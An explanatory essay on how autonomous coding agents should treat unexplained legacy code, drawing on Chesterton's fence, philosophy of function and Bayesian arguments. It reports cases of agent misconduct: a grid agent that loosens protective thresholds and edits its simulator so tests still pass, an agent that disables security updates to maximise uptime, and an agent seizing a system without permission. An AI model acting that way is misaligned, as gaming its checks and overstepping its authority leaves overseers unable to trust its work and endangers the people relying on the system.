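# How autonomous agents should handle unknown functions in systems they have taken over

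## The problem of the unknown function

An unknown function is a part of a software system whose purpose the current maintainer does not know, even if they can read its code. Old systems tend to accumulate such parts. Payroll or ordering software may run for decades, and in that time its builders change jobs, its documentation goes out of date, and hurried repairs stay in place after everyone has forgotten the emergency. Anyone who maintains an inherited system, one they run but did not build, eventually has to decide what to do about code that nobody can explain.

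The maintainer is increasingly an autonomous agent, which is software that chooses and carries out its own actions to complete a task. Most such agents are language models with tools. An agent may have taken over a system because the owner assigned it the work or because it seized control without permission. If it seized control, the question of its authority comes before any engineering question.

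### How an agent acts on a system

The language model inside an agent takes in and returns text, and cannot operate a computer by itself. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding agents, calls the ordinary program around the model the "harness" and uses "agent" for the two working together. The harness keeps a history that starts with the task, and sends it to the model with a list of available tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a request to run a command or edit a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends the history back to the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where it ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user.

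This cycle does not separate commands that read from commands that change things. A request to list the files in a folder and a request to delete the folder are both lines of text, and both can reach the machine by the same route. As Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put it in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, "Every call can change real state." According to *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026), coding agents also work under the privileges of a user or an automated pipeline, so changes to files, running processes and configuration are part of their normal work. When an older code assistant made a mistake, the result was a bad suggestion on a screen, which a programmer could decline. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, see the main source of danger in the move from suggestion to execution, after which the same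 mistake can alter code or infrastructure before anyone looks.

Many harnesses ask the user to approve any command that is not on a list of permitted ones. Some run commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system in which actions do not reach the real one. These safeguards have gaps. In Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, the sandbox covered only the built-in command-line tool, and tools that the user had connected from outside had to enforce their own limits. People also tire of approving requests. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but someone who approves them that often is probably not studying each one.

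### The function adjust_batch()

For example, an agent maintains an inherited ordering system, and the company asks it to cut the system's running cost. While looking for savings, the agent finds `adjust_batch()`, a 40-line function that has no comments and that nobody has changed in six years. The logs show no calls to it, but only 90 days of logs remain.

A function that never runs uses almost no computing time, so if removing this one saves money, the saving must come from something kept for it, such as a database table that the company pays to store and back up. The agent's first few requests, to search the code for the function's name, print the file and fetch the change history, are harmless, but the next could be a deletion.

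Suppose the 40 lines are clear enough. The function takes a batch of orders, looks up each product in a table of limits, lowers any quantity that exceeds the limit, and writes the batch back to the database. The agent now knows roughly what the function does, but not what the limits are, because they are stored in the database, not the code. If the table is empty, the function leaves every order unchanged.

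The function's purpose is unknown. Perhaps a supplier once refused large shipments, or the law caps how much of some chemical one customer may buy. The label printer may have failed on five-digit quantities, or the limits may have belonged to a promotion that ended years ago. The same 40 lines of code fit all of these explanations, but the agent should keep the function if it enforces a legal cap and can probably delete it if it is left over from a promotion.

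A code search won't find all the people and programs that depend on the function. It finds the places where other code mentions `adjust_batch()` by name, but it misses a scheduler on another machine that runs the function every December and a partner company's program that triggers it over the network. It also misses the warehouse clerk who has never heard of the function but has noticed that no order above 500 units ever arrives and has arranged the shelves to suit. Once a system has enough users, somebody will rely on almost anything it observably does, whether or not it was promised.

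An agent may not know what a function does, why it is there, or who depends on it, and learning one of these does not necessarily reveal the others. An old support ticket might explain the function's original purpose, the reason for the limits, but not its present role, which is what it does now for the people and programs that depend on it. The accounts department might insist that the function matters without anyone there knowing how it works. Reading the code helps only with what the function does, and doesn't always explain that fully.

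### Why the reasons are missing

Human programmers also face this difficulty. In *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers asked professional developers to list questions about code that they had recently found hard to answer. They received 371 questions from 179 people, and the most frequent categories concerned intent and rationale: what the code does, what its author meant it to do, and why they wrote it this way.

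One explanation is that the reasons were never in the text. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the real product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, and that code and documents are by-products. Someone who holds the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is. In Naur's main example, one group of programmers set out to extend a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, that another group had written. The second group had the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Several of their major proposals still ignored facilities that the documents discussed at length, and would have added patches to a structure that already did the job. The first group saw the problem at once.

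That case is informative, but Naur's evidence is a couple of stories about large programs. The further claim that such knowledge cannot, even in principle, be written down as rules goes well beyond that evidence. An agent needs to know much less to handle a 40-line function. A comment reading "legal limit, do not remove" would have given it most of what it needed.

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*. They took 63 commits (recorded changes to code) from five widely used open-source Java projects and traced where the developers had written down their reasons. The short message attached to a commit mostly gave the goal of the change. The need behind it and the alternatives considered appeared more often in bug reports and in the discussions that accompany a proposed change. In one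 example, from the networking library OkHttp, the message mentions only dropping support for a protocol extension called ALPN. The reason, recorded elsewhere, was that a fault in Android 4.4 could crash programs that used ALPN.

A language model can do some of this digging. The tool that Sun and colleagues built found 93.2% of the sentences that expressed a goal, need or alternative, although only 51.4% of the sentences it picked out did so. But the researchers tested it on favourable cases. They chose commits from popular public projects, filtered them to favour changes with a recoverable rationale, and had at least one linked document for each. A private ordering system whose bug tracker was switched off four years ago has far fewer records to search.

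### The options and the two errors

With `adjust_batch()` on the screen, the agent can do any of the following:

- Leave the function as it is and look for savings elsewhere.
- Observe it, by reading the code and its history, searching for callers, and watching the logs for longer.
- Experiment, either by running it on invented orders in a sandbox or by disabling it in the real system, keeping it restorable, and waiting for complaints. Engineers call this switch-off test a scream test.
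- Change it, for instance by moving the table of limits to cheaper storage and rewriting the function to match.
- Remove it, perhaps together with the table.
- Ask somebody who may know, and wait for the answer.

These options overlap. An agent that adds a line to record every call means only to observe, but it has changed live code. Asking takes up another person's time, and that person may know no more than the agent does.

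Two errors are possible in the end. The agent can remove something that people need, or it can keep something that does harm, where harm includes plain waste. A little arithmetic shows how they trade off. Let *p* be the probability that somebody needs the function, *L* the net loss if the agent removes it and somebody does, and *h* the net loss from keeping it if nobody does. Removal then has an expected loss of *pL* and keeping has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*h*, so removal is the better bet only when

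*p* < *h* / (*h* + *L*).

Suppose the function's table costs 200 dollars a year and wrongly removing the function would cost 50,000 dollars in spoiled orders. The agent should then remove the function only if it puts the chance that anybody needs it below about 0.4%, or 1 in 250. Ninety days without activity is weak evidence that the chance is that low, because a random 90-day window misses a once-a-year job about three times in four. If the function also contained a security hole with an expected damage of 50,000 dollars, the threshold would rise to about one half, and keeping the function would no longer look like the safe choice.

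The formula is crude because a function can be both needed and harmful, and the agent will seldom have good figures for *L*. It also compares only keeping and removing the function, although much of the benefit comes from easier steps that can change *p* before the agent commits to either.

The agent's instructions can also distort the comparison. If the agent is told to cut running costs, the 200 dollars this year counts towards its task, but the spoiled orders next December do not. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, gives a similar hypothetical case in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts.

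### How an agent's position differs from a human maintainer's

A human engineer who joined the company last week would have the same 40 lines to read and the same three gaps in knowledge. The agent's position differs in other ways, most of which make a wrong guess more harmful.

The most obvious difference between an agent and a human engineer is speed. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, between a user's message and the reply. An engineer who removes old functions by hand may well hear a complaint about the first before reaching the tenth. An agent can remove fifty in a morning, and when the complaints come, somebody has to work out which removal caused which failure. But speed also makes it easier to be careful. An agent might need only a few minutes to read six years of change history that would take a person days, so it has less excuse for skipping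 that step.

Agents also tend to hold more power than the job needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes how an agent gets authority either from a user who delegates it or from the organisation, which issues it to the agent's own identity. Either way, the agent should get only the privileges the job requires, a rule known as least privilege, but organisations rarely manage this in practice. The paper cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privileges than they needed. These figures are not specific to AI agents, and human staff hold plenty of unused permissions too. The paper suggests that excess privileges persist because the people who hold them mostly never use them. An agent that tries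 one way after another to lower a bill seems more likely to use them. It may be able to delete `adjust_batch()` only because somebody chose a careless setting when installing it.

Agents also lack the memory that engineers build up of a system. In 2006 LaToza, Venolia and DeLine reported, from two surveys and eleven interviews, that developers recover unwritten knowledge by exploring code and interrupting their teammates, then keep it only in their heads. This is a poor way to store knowledge, but an engineer who has been around for a few years carries a good deal of it. An agent does not accumulate this knowledge by default. The technology news site VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that, for agents that work over long periods, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

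Written notes can partly solve this problem. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had an agent keep a progress file over several days of work, including its failed attempts, because later sessions would otherwise repeat them. Such notes preserve what the agent itself has learned. If last week's session found that the accounts department relies on `adjust_batch()` and wrote that down, today's session can use it. But the file cannot include what happened six years ago, when the agent was not there and nobody else was taking notes.

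Finally, an agent can run as many copies at once. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that grows by starting more copies of the harness, none of which needs to hold state. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model share biases and blind spots and can fail together on the same input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar risk across whole sectors, since a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it. It adds that even separately developed models may share weaknesses.

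If 300 companies run the same ordering software and each hands it to an agent built on the same model, all 300 agents may misread `adjust_batch()` in the same way in the same week. Human engineers would misread it in different ways and at different times, so the first few accidents would warn the rest. Within a single company, if the agent asks a second copy of itself whether the function looks safe to delete, the copy's agreement is much weaker evidence than a second engineer's would be, because whatever misled the first copy is likely to mislead the other.

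## What it means to know a function's purpose

Someone who asks what `adjust_batch()` is for could mean what the code does, why somebody wrote it, or what depends on it now. In new code the three answers usually match, because a programmer has just written something that does what somebody asked for, but they diverge as the system ages.

Suppose the limit exists because a supplier refused shipments of more than 500 units, and the company dropped that supplier years ago. The original purpose has lapsed, but the limit still keeps deliveries small enough for the warehouse clerk's shelves. The function now has a role its author never thought of, although its code hasn't changed.

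A function can also stop having any effect while its original purpose still matters. Suppose the programmer wrote the function to enforce a legal cap on sales of some chemical, and the law still applies, but someone emptied the table of limits while moving the database. The function now leaves every order unchanged, and nobody relies on it. An agent that looked only at the function's present role would delete it, but the right response is to refill the table.

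Philosophers have argued for decades about what determines a thing's function. Most of their examples are organs such as hearts and kidneys, but the two main answers also apply quite well to software.

### Function as the reason a thing is there

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed the simpler version of the historical account in 1973. Godfrey-Smith's *Functions* quotes the wording from Wright's later book, in which the function of X is Z if X "is there because it does Z" and Z is a result of X's being there. This separates functions from lucky side benefits. For example, noses hold up glasses, but that isn't why people have noses.

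Wright's formula fits new software badly. A function that a programmer wrote this morning is there because of what the programmer expected it to do, not because of what it does, since it has not done anything yet. The programmer's expectation may also be wrong.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues for a more careful version, which she first published in 1984 and which covers this case. Very roughly, a thing can get a "proper function" in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and exist because they did that job. Or it may be made by something that has a job of its own and normally does it by making things of this kind. A library routine that programmers keep copying because it works fits the first description. `adjust_batch()` fits the second, because Millikan counts a person's intentions among the things that have proper functions, and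 the programmer wrote the code to carry out an intention to cap orders.

On this account, a thing can have a function that it is unable to perform. Millikan's example is a defective can opener, which is still for opening cans even if it can't open one. Similarly, `adjust_batch()` is still for enforcing the legal cap even when its table is empty. A maintainer can therefore use the historical account to work out what a piece of code was supposed to do and whether it still does it. Without knowing both, the maintainer has no basis for calling the code broken.

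Millikan raises an objection to her own view. If scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function, because the heart has no history. Millikan accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold. She argues that nothing nearly that complex has ever arisen without the right kind of history.

That seems a fair reply about hearts. It helps a maintainer less, because software contains many accidents that matter even though they are simple. A programmer might leave in a slow loop, and the delay might stop two other programs from writing to the same file at once. On the historical account, preventing that collision is not the loop's function. Perhaps that is the correct use of the word, but deleting the loop would still lead to a corrupted file.

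### Function as a contribution to a larger system

Cummins (1975) argued in *Functional Analysis* that scientists talk about functions to explain how a larger system does something. They choose a capacity of the whole system, split it into simpler capacities of the parts, and show how the parts together produce the result. For example, a worker's function on an assembly line is whatever the worker does that helps explain the line's output. Cummins rejected the assumption that a function has to explain why a thing is there.

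Cummins illustrates the difference with a sundial that nobody made. A stone fragment from a ruined building fell onto a mosaic and stuck there, and local people have used its shadow to tell the time for centuries. A visitor would be right to say that the stone functions as a sundial, but wrong to add that someone put it there to cast a shadow. The warehouse clerk relies on `adjust_batch()` much as the local people rely on the stone.

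A maintainer can use this causal-role account, as philosophers call it, to work out what this part enables the system to do today. The answer depends on which capacity the maintainer has in mind. Cummins notes that on a production line making several products, a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one product and essential to another. Likewise, `adjust_batch()` may contribute nothing to the system's ability to send invoices but be essential for obeying the law. An agent with orders to cut costs will tend to think about the capacities that show up in the bill, so it needs to consider the others deliberately.

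The main objection to Cummins's account is that it doesn't allow for malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life lacks that function on Cummins's view, and Cummins accepts this consequence. By the same reasoning, `adjust_batch()` with an empty table has no function in keeping the company within the law. That accurately describes what it contributes, but it gives the agent no reason to think that something needs repair.

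Godfrey-Smith holds that both kinds of function are real, important and distinct, and resists the philosopher Philip Kitcher's attempt to unite them under the idea of design. Millikan similarly calls Cummins's notion illuminating but says it captures what a thing functions as, not what it is for. A maintainer has good reason to agree with them, because deciding what to repair and predicting what a deletion will break require different information.

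### A stud that came to hold up a floor

A programmer rebuilding a bathroom found a vertical stud in the way. Its original purpose was obvious: it was part of the partition for a closet that the owner no longer needed. Chesterton's fence, the rule that nobody should remove a fence before learning why it is there, would have permitted the owner to remove the stud. But earlier, badly planned changes to the house had shifted weight onto it, making it "accidentally load-bearing," as the programmer put it, and it now helped hold up the second floor.

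The historical account's answer is true here, but an owner who acted on it alone could bring down part of the house. The owner needed to know what was resting on the stud, and could learn that only by inspecting the building in its current state. Similarly, the agent would still need to investigate `adjust_batch()` further after learning that the supplier is long gone.

Biologists call such a change of use exaptation. Feathers, for example, may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then kept animals warm, and only later made good flight surfaces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics complain that historical accounts are vague about when a trait gains or loses a function. In software, a maintainer can sometimes set the date. If the owner of the house decides to leave the stud in because it holds up the floor, then from that day it is there for that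 reason. A maintainer who keeps a function for the clerk's sake, and writes that down, has given it a new purpose that the next maintainer can find.

### Dependence on by-products

People and programs can come to depend on effects that nobody would list as part of a function's job. Engineers call this Hyrum's law, after a Google engineer who noticed it while changing low-level infrastructure. Taken literally, it means that every observable behaviour of a widely used interface (the set of requests through which other programs use a piece of software) will have someone or something depending on it.

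The order of items in a hash table is a well-known case. A hash table stores data for fast lookup, and its designers usually promise nothing about the order in which a program will get the items back. If the order stays the same in practice, programmers write code that works only with that order, often without noticing. In *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, the programmer eaftan recommends randomising the order each time a program starts, but keeping it fixed while the program runs, so that nobody can come to rely on it. This works well for designers who do it early. An agent that inherits a ten-year-old system arrives after the dependencies have formed, and randomising anything at that point would probably break the code that relies on it.

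`adjust_batch()` also has by-products. Perhaps it writes orders back sorted by product code, because that made the limits easier to look up, and the program that prints the warehouse's picking lists needs them in that order. An agent could rewrite the function to apply the same limits and run a test that compared the quantities, but lose the sort order and leave warehouse staff walking much further to collect the items. The function's speed could also matter if another program relies on getting a result within two seconds.

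Cummins discussed the noise of the heart, a biological by-product. The heart's changing rate explains why the circulatory system can throb at different tempos, so on a loose reading of his account, the heart has the function of making a throbbing sound. He replied that talk of functions becomes more strained the more the parts do the same kind of thing as the whole. That is a reasonable reply for a biologist explaining circulation, but a doctor with a stethoscope relies on the noise, and a maintainer has to take into account anyone who relies on a by-product in this way.

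Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb from very large systems, and an agent shouldn't take it literally everywhere. An ordering system with thirty users and one partner company will have many behaviours that nobody depends on. The law also doesn't help the agent find the behaviours that people do depend on. Feathers points out in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that any project with users can find out from their complaints, which usually come soon after something breaks. He adds that users can force a project to preserve behaviour that its developers never wanted. The agent should therefore find out that the picking lists depend on the sort order before it decides whether the company should keep supporting that dependence.

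### A shutdown that looks like a fault

Some functions do their job by interrupting the rest of the system. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

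Marklund and colleagues use the example to argue that a highly capable agent with a slightly wrong objective is dangerous. Their agent may know exactly what the shutdowns are for and have no incentive to care, in which case further investigation would not help. But a well-meaning agent could make the same change by mistake, because the records make that mistake easy.

Suppose a grid's protective function triggers ten shutdowns a year, which cost 20,000 dollars each, or 200,000 dollars in total. Without them, there would be a one-in-twenty chance each year of a fire destroying equipment worth 10 million dollars. That is an expected loss of 500,000 dollars a year, so the shutdowns are well worth their cost. Yet five years of logs would show fifty outages caused by the function and no fires, because logs don't record fires that were prevented. An agent that relied only on those logs would conclude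 that the function was the grid's worst fault.

Cummins's account gives the right answer only if the agent picks the right capacity. The shutdowns interrupt the power supply now, but supplying power for the next thirty years depends on them. In this case the original purpose is the better guide. The agent would learn more from one sentence in a design document giving the temperature at which a transformer fails than from five years of logs. `adjust_batch()` is a mild example of the same problem, because whenever it has any effect, a customer receives less than they ordered, and a sales report would show only the lost revenue.

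A simulation is one of the few ways to learn what would happen without a safeguard while the safeguard stays in place. Once the agent has edited the simulator to get the answer it needs, neither the agent nor its owner can use it to find out whether the new thresholds are safe.

### A working test

These cases suggest that an agent knows enough about a function when it can say what would break, for whom and when, if the function were gone. For `adjust_batch()`, a good answer might be that orders above 500 units would reach the warehouse, the clerk would have no shelf to hold them, and the trouble would start with the December rush.

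If the agent knows what would break, it can estimate the loss *L* from a wrong removal. If it knows who would be affected, it knows whom to ask. If it knows when the break would happen, it knows how long to wait before treating a lack of complaints as evidence that the removal was safe, which matters most for functions that rarely run. "Nothing, for anybody" is also an acceptable answer if the agent can support it, for instance by showing that the only program that called the function has been off for four years and that every limit in the table belongs to a discontinued product.

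The standard is lower than Naur's, since an agent can pass the test without learning why somebody chose 500. It still rules out a common kind of partial knowledge, which is knowing that code is needed but not what it does. Programmers tell a story about an aircraft simulation that had passed through several research institutes. One loop had a comment from someone who did not know what it was for, but had tried removing it and found that everything broke. That comment is a good reason to leave the loop alone, but it would not help anyone who had to replace it.

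Asking what would break without a function gives wrong answers when a system has backups. Cummins observes that a person's left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, although a person with a healthy right kidney could do without it. If a second check at the payment stage also enforces the legal cap, the agent can truthfully report that nothing would break without `adjust_batch()`, and it can report the same about the payment check. An agent that removed both for this reason would leave nothing enforcing the cap. The agent can ask what would break if the function were gone and something else failed too, but it cannot ask this about every pair of functions, because a system with 1,000 functions has 499,500 pairs. In practice, it would have to concentrate on parts that appear to do the same job and parts that guard against something serious.

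The test also misses code that is already broken. Because the table of limits is empty, deleting `adjust_batch()` would change nothing for anybody, so the test doesn't reveal that the company has stopped enforcing the legal cap. When deleting a function would change nothing, the agent should therefore also find out what the function was meant to do and whether anybody still needs that done.

The grid example shows another gap, because the agent removes nothing. It changes a few numbers, and the protective function keeps running. For such a change, the agent has to ask what would break if the function behaved in the new way, which can be harder to answer than what would break if it were removed.

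Finally, a language model can produce a fluent account of what would break whether or not it has checked anything. The agent's answer deserves more trust if the agent cites a record for each part, such as a log entry or a message from the clerk. The answer should also be possible to refute. If the agent predicts that the warehouse cannot handle an order above 500 units, a single delivery note for an 800-unit order that shipped without trouble would show that the agent has misunderstood the function.

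## What a function's existence tells the agent

Even before the agent finds out what would break without `adjust_batch()`, the function's existence is one piece of evidence. Somebody wrote it, and nobody has deleted it in six years. Many programmers take that as a reason to leave code alone until they understand it, which is Chesterton's fence applied to software.

### Chesterton's argument

The English writer G. K. Chesterton set out the rule in "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in his 1929 book *The Thing*. *On Chesterton's Fence* (Muehlenberg, 2022) reprints the opening paragraphs, in which a fence or gate stands across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells the first to "go away and think." If the first reformer returns and can explain the fence's use, the second may let the first destroy it.

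Chesterton defends this principle by pointing out that fences don't grow by themselves and sleepwalkers don't build them. Someone put the fence up and had "some reason for thinking it would be a good thing". If it looks entirely meaningless, the observer has very probably missed something. Chesterton was defending the family against social reformers, but he thought the principle applied to small things as well as institutions.

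The rule still allows removal. Someone who knows how a thing arose may conclude that its purposes were bad, that they have become bad, or that it no longer serves them. Chesterton thought Joan of Arc was entitled to stop wearing skirts because she knew why women wore them.

Most people know a one-line version of the rule, that you should find out why a fence went up before you take it down. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* reports that this wording comes from a notebook John F. Kennedy kept in 1945. It covers only the fence's original purpose. In Chesterton's own text, the reformer must also see the fence's use, which could include its present role. A maintainer needs to know both the original purpose and the present role, as the bathroom stud that had come to hold up a floor shows.

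The argument rests on three claims: somebody had a reason for putting the fence there, that reason may still hold, and a person who doesn't know the reason can't judge well whether it does. All three need some qualification when the fence is a piece of code.

### Did somebody have a reason?

Somebody almost certainly had a reason for writing `adjust_batch()`, but not necessarily for every detail in it. Primo Levi, the Italian chemist and writer, describes an example in the "Chromium" chapter of *The Periodic Table*, which Albertus summarises in *The Human Aspects of Chemistry and Chemical Practice*. Levi's factory had thousands of blocks of solidified paint. The laboratory's records listed the chromium oxide in every batch of one ingredient as exactly 29.5%, which was suspiciously regular for material from several suppliers. The instruction card told the analyst to add 23 drops of a reagent,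 apparently a miscopying of "2 or 3" on an older card.

The card said 23 drops because somebody had miscopied it, and the analyst had followed it in test after test. A reformer who refused to change the number before learning its purpose would never have corrected it, so "this is a mistake" has to count as an explanation under the rule. The limit of 500 in the ordering system could also be a slip for 5,000. Levi confirmed the error by finding an earlier version of the card, and an agent with access to the change history can often check in the same way.

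Even if a programmer had a real reason for adding a function, it may have been a weak one. Building a fence across a road takes timber and a day's work, so whoever built it probably cared about the result, whereas a programmer can paste in 40 lines in a minute, perhaps to get through a demonstration that afternoon.

### Does the reason still hold?

Chesterton's argument relies only on the claim that a function's original reason *may* still hold. That is nearly always true, so it doesn't help much. The agent needs to know how likely the reason is to still hold. If one reason in ten lapses each year, a function's original reason has a 53% chance of surviving six years (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The true lapse rate could be much higher for sales promotions and much lower for laws.

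A function's age can also suggest that it is still needed, because a function that has run for years has had time to acquire dependants its author never thought of, such as the warehouse clerk. The agent can therefore infer very little from six years without a change alone.

### Is someone who cannot see the reason badly placed to judge?

That depends on how hard they have looked. Suppose the agent, knowing that the logs show 90 days without a call, puts the chance that somebody still needs `adjust_batch()` at 0.3. It then searches for a reason and finds none. Let *s* be the probability that such a search would have found the reason if somebody did need the function. The probability that somebody needs it is now

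0.3(1 − *s*) / (0.3(1 − *s*) + 0.7).

If the agent has only read the 40 lines, *s* might be 0.1, and the probability falls slightly, to 0.28. If it has also gone through six years of support tickets and asked the warehouse and the accounts department, *s* might be 0.8, and the probability falls to 0.08. Failing to see a use after a glance, as Chesterton's reformer does, is hardly evidence that there is none, but failing to find one after a thorough search is. A maintainer who gave such a search no weight could never remove a function that had no purpose.

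The agent has to estimate *s*, and it is likely to guess too high, because a search through every surviving record feels thorough even if the one relevant record disappeared with the old bug tracker. Chesterton's warning that people overlook "some whole aspect of the question" seems most useful here.

### What surviving a clean-up is worth

Besides the fact that somebody wrote the function, the agent can use the fact that nobody has deleted it as evidence, provided that somebody was deleting code from the system.

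Suppose a team removed what it thought was dead code from the ordering system three years ago. The team was fairly careful, so a function that somebody needed had a 0.95 chance of surviving, while a function that nobody needed had a 0.5 chance. The agent's starting probability is still 0.3.

Imagine 1,000 functions like this one. Somebody needs 300 of them, and 285 of those survive the clean-up. Nobody needs the other 700, and 350 of those survive. So of the 635 functions still there, somebody needs 285, or 45%. In the usual notation,

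*P*(needed | survived) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.45.

If there was never a clean-up, all 1,000 functions are still there, including the 300 that somebody needs, so the probability that a given function is needed stays at 0.3. A clean-up changes that estimate according to the ratio between the survival rates of needed and unneeded functions, here 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9. If the two rates are equal, a function's survival is not evidence of whether it is needed.

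| History of the system | Needed function survives | Unneeded function survives | Probability that somebody needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clean-up | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Even chance that there was one clean-up | 0.975 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| One clean-up | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Two independent clean-ups | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| One clean-up that spared all unexplained code | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

The last row is a problem for Chesterton's rule of keeping whatever you can't explain. If earlier maintainers followed the rule, an unexplained function would have survived whether or not anybody needed it. Each maintainer might have been reassured by the previous one's decision to keep it, although none of them had learned anything about it. A newcomer can therefore learn less from a function's survival when earlier maintainers followed the rule more faithfully.

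A migration can also weed out useless functions if programmers have to rewrite each one by hand, because the work gives them a reason to drop the ones nobody needs. A migration that copies the whole disk gives them no such reason. If a function costs 20,000 dollars a year, somebody has probably asked at budget time why it is needed and got an answer, but nobody asks about the 200 dollars a year that the company spends on the table behind `adjust_batch()`. An agent looking for savings should therefore expect expensive items to have better reasons behind them, on average, than cheap ones.

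The timing of the selection also matters. The function's survival of the clean-up three years ago is evidence that somebody needed it then, but the agent wants to know whether anybody will need it next December.

In this example, none of these estimates changes the decision, because both 0.30 and 0.45 are far above the threshold of about 0.4% for removing the function. But the clean-up affects how much more evidence the agent needs before it can remove the function. If it starts from 0.30, it needs evidence that is about 100 times more likely if nobody needs the function than if somebody does, and if it starts from 0.45, about 200 times more likely.

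### Inferring what people want from a single state

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The designer has to specify the reward, and designers forget to include things they care about. A robot rewarded only for reaching a door will walk through a vase that stands in the way.

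They reason that a person has usually been living in the room before the robot arrives, and has already arranged it to suit themselves. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that the occupant, Alice, has been walking round it and so cares about it. The robot sees only the room as Alice left it, with no recording of her behaviour.

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works backwards from that one state, *s*₀. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features of the room, such as the number of broken vases, and it has to find the weights, *θ*. It also assumes that Alice has been acting for *T* steps and chooses sensibly but not perfectly. When two actions are about equally good for her she picks almost at random, and when one is much better she nearly always takes it. For any candidate *θ*, the algorithm can then work out how likely Alice was to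 leave the room in the state the robot found:

*p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *θ*),

where the sum runs over every possible history *τ* that ends in *s*₀. The probability of each history is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action Alice took and of each result that followed. The algorithm searches for the weights that make *s*₀ most likely, with a mild preference for some weights over others before it has seen the room. It adds these weights to the reward the designer specified, and the robot acts on the total.

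The clean-up calculation also works for the vase. Suppose there are two equally short ways across the room and one goes through the vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, it survives one crossing with probability 0.5. If she does, it survives with probability 0.95. An intact vase after one crossing therefore favours the view that she cares by a factor of 1.9, the same as one clean-up did for `adjust_batch()`. After ten crossings, the factor is more than 600. Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied *T*. The longer the algorithm assumed Alice had been acting, the more strongly it treated an intact vase as a sign that she wanted it intact.

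They tried the algorithm in a set of small simulated worlds, with these results when the robot knew where Alice had started:

| World | What the designer rewarded | What the algorithm inferred | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | Reaching a door | Broken vases are bad | Walked round the vase |
| Toy train | Reaching a door | Broken trains and vases are bad, and the train's position doesn't matter | Avoided both |
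| Apples | Nothing | Apples belong in the basket | Picked apples |
| Batteries | Reaching a door | The train should keep running, and batteries are undesirable | Put the battery in the train |
| Far-away vase | Reaching a door | Almost nothing about vases | Broke the vase |

In the battery world, Alice had started with two batteries and left one, and the train was running. The algorithm correctly inferred that the robot should use the last battery to keep the train going, whereas methods that penalise any change to the world count using the battery as damage. The algorithm also concluded that Alice disliked batteries. It couldn't avoid this, because a person who wants the train to run leaves the room in almost the same state as a person who wants to get rid of batteries.

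Code has this ambiguity too. If every order in the database is for 500 units or fewer, the company may want small orders, or it may want something else that happens to coincide with small orders.

### Why the far-away vase gets broken

In the last world, the vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. She would have left it intact whether she treasured it or had never noticed it, so the intact vase is no evidence of whether she values it. Likewise, if nobody ever cleaned up a system, a function's existence doesn't show whether anyone needs it.

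A lack of information needn't have led to a broken vase, though. The algorithm produces a single best guess for each weight, and its guess for broken vases was close to zero, so the robot acted as if Alice did not care, when it merely had no evidence that she did. An agent that keeps a probability would do better. If nobody ever cleaned up the ordering system, the chance that somebody needs `adjust_batch()` stays at 0.3, which is plenty to justify caution.

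The robot did avoid the far-away vase when Shah and colleagues did not tell it where Alice had started, and it treated every starting point as equally likely. From some of those points, her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase was again evidence that she wanted to avoid breaking it. The same reasoning applies to the row of the table above for an even chance of a clean-up. An agent that does not know whether anybody ever selected which functions to keep should allow for the possibility that somebody did.

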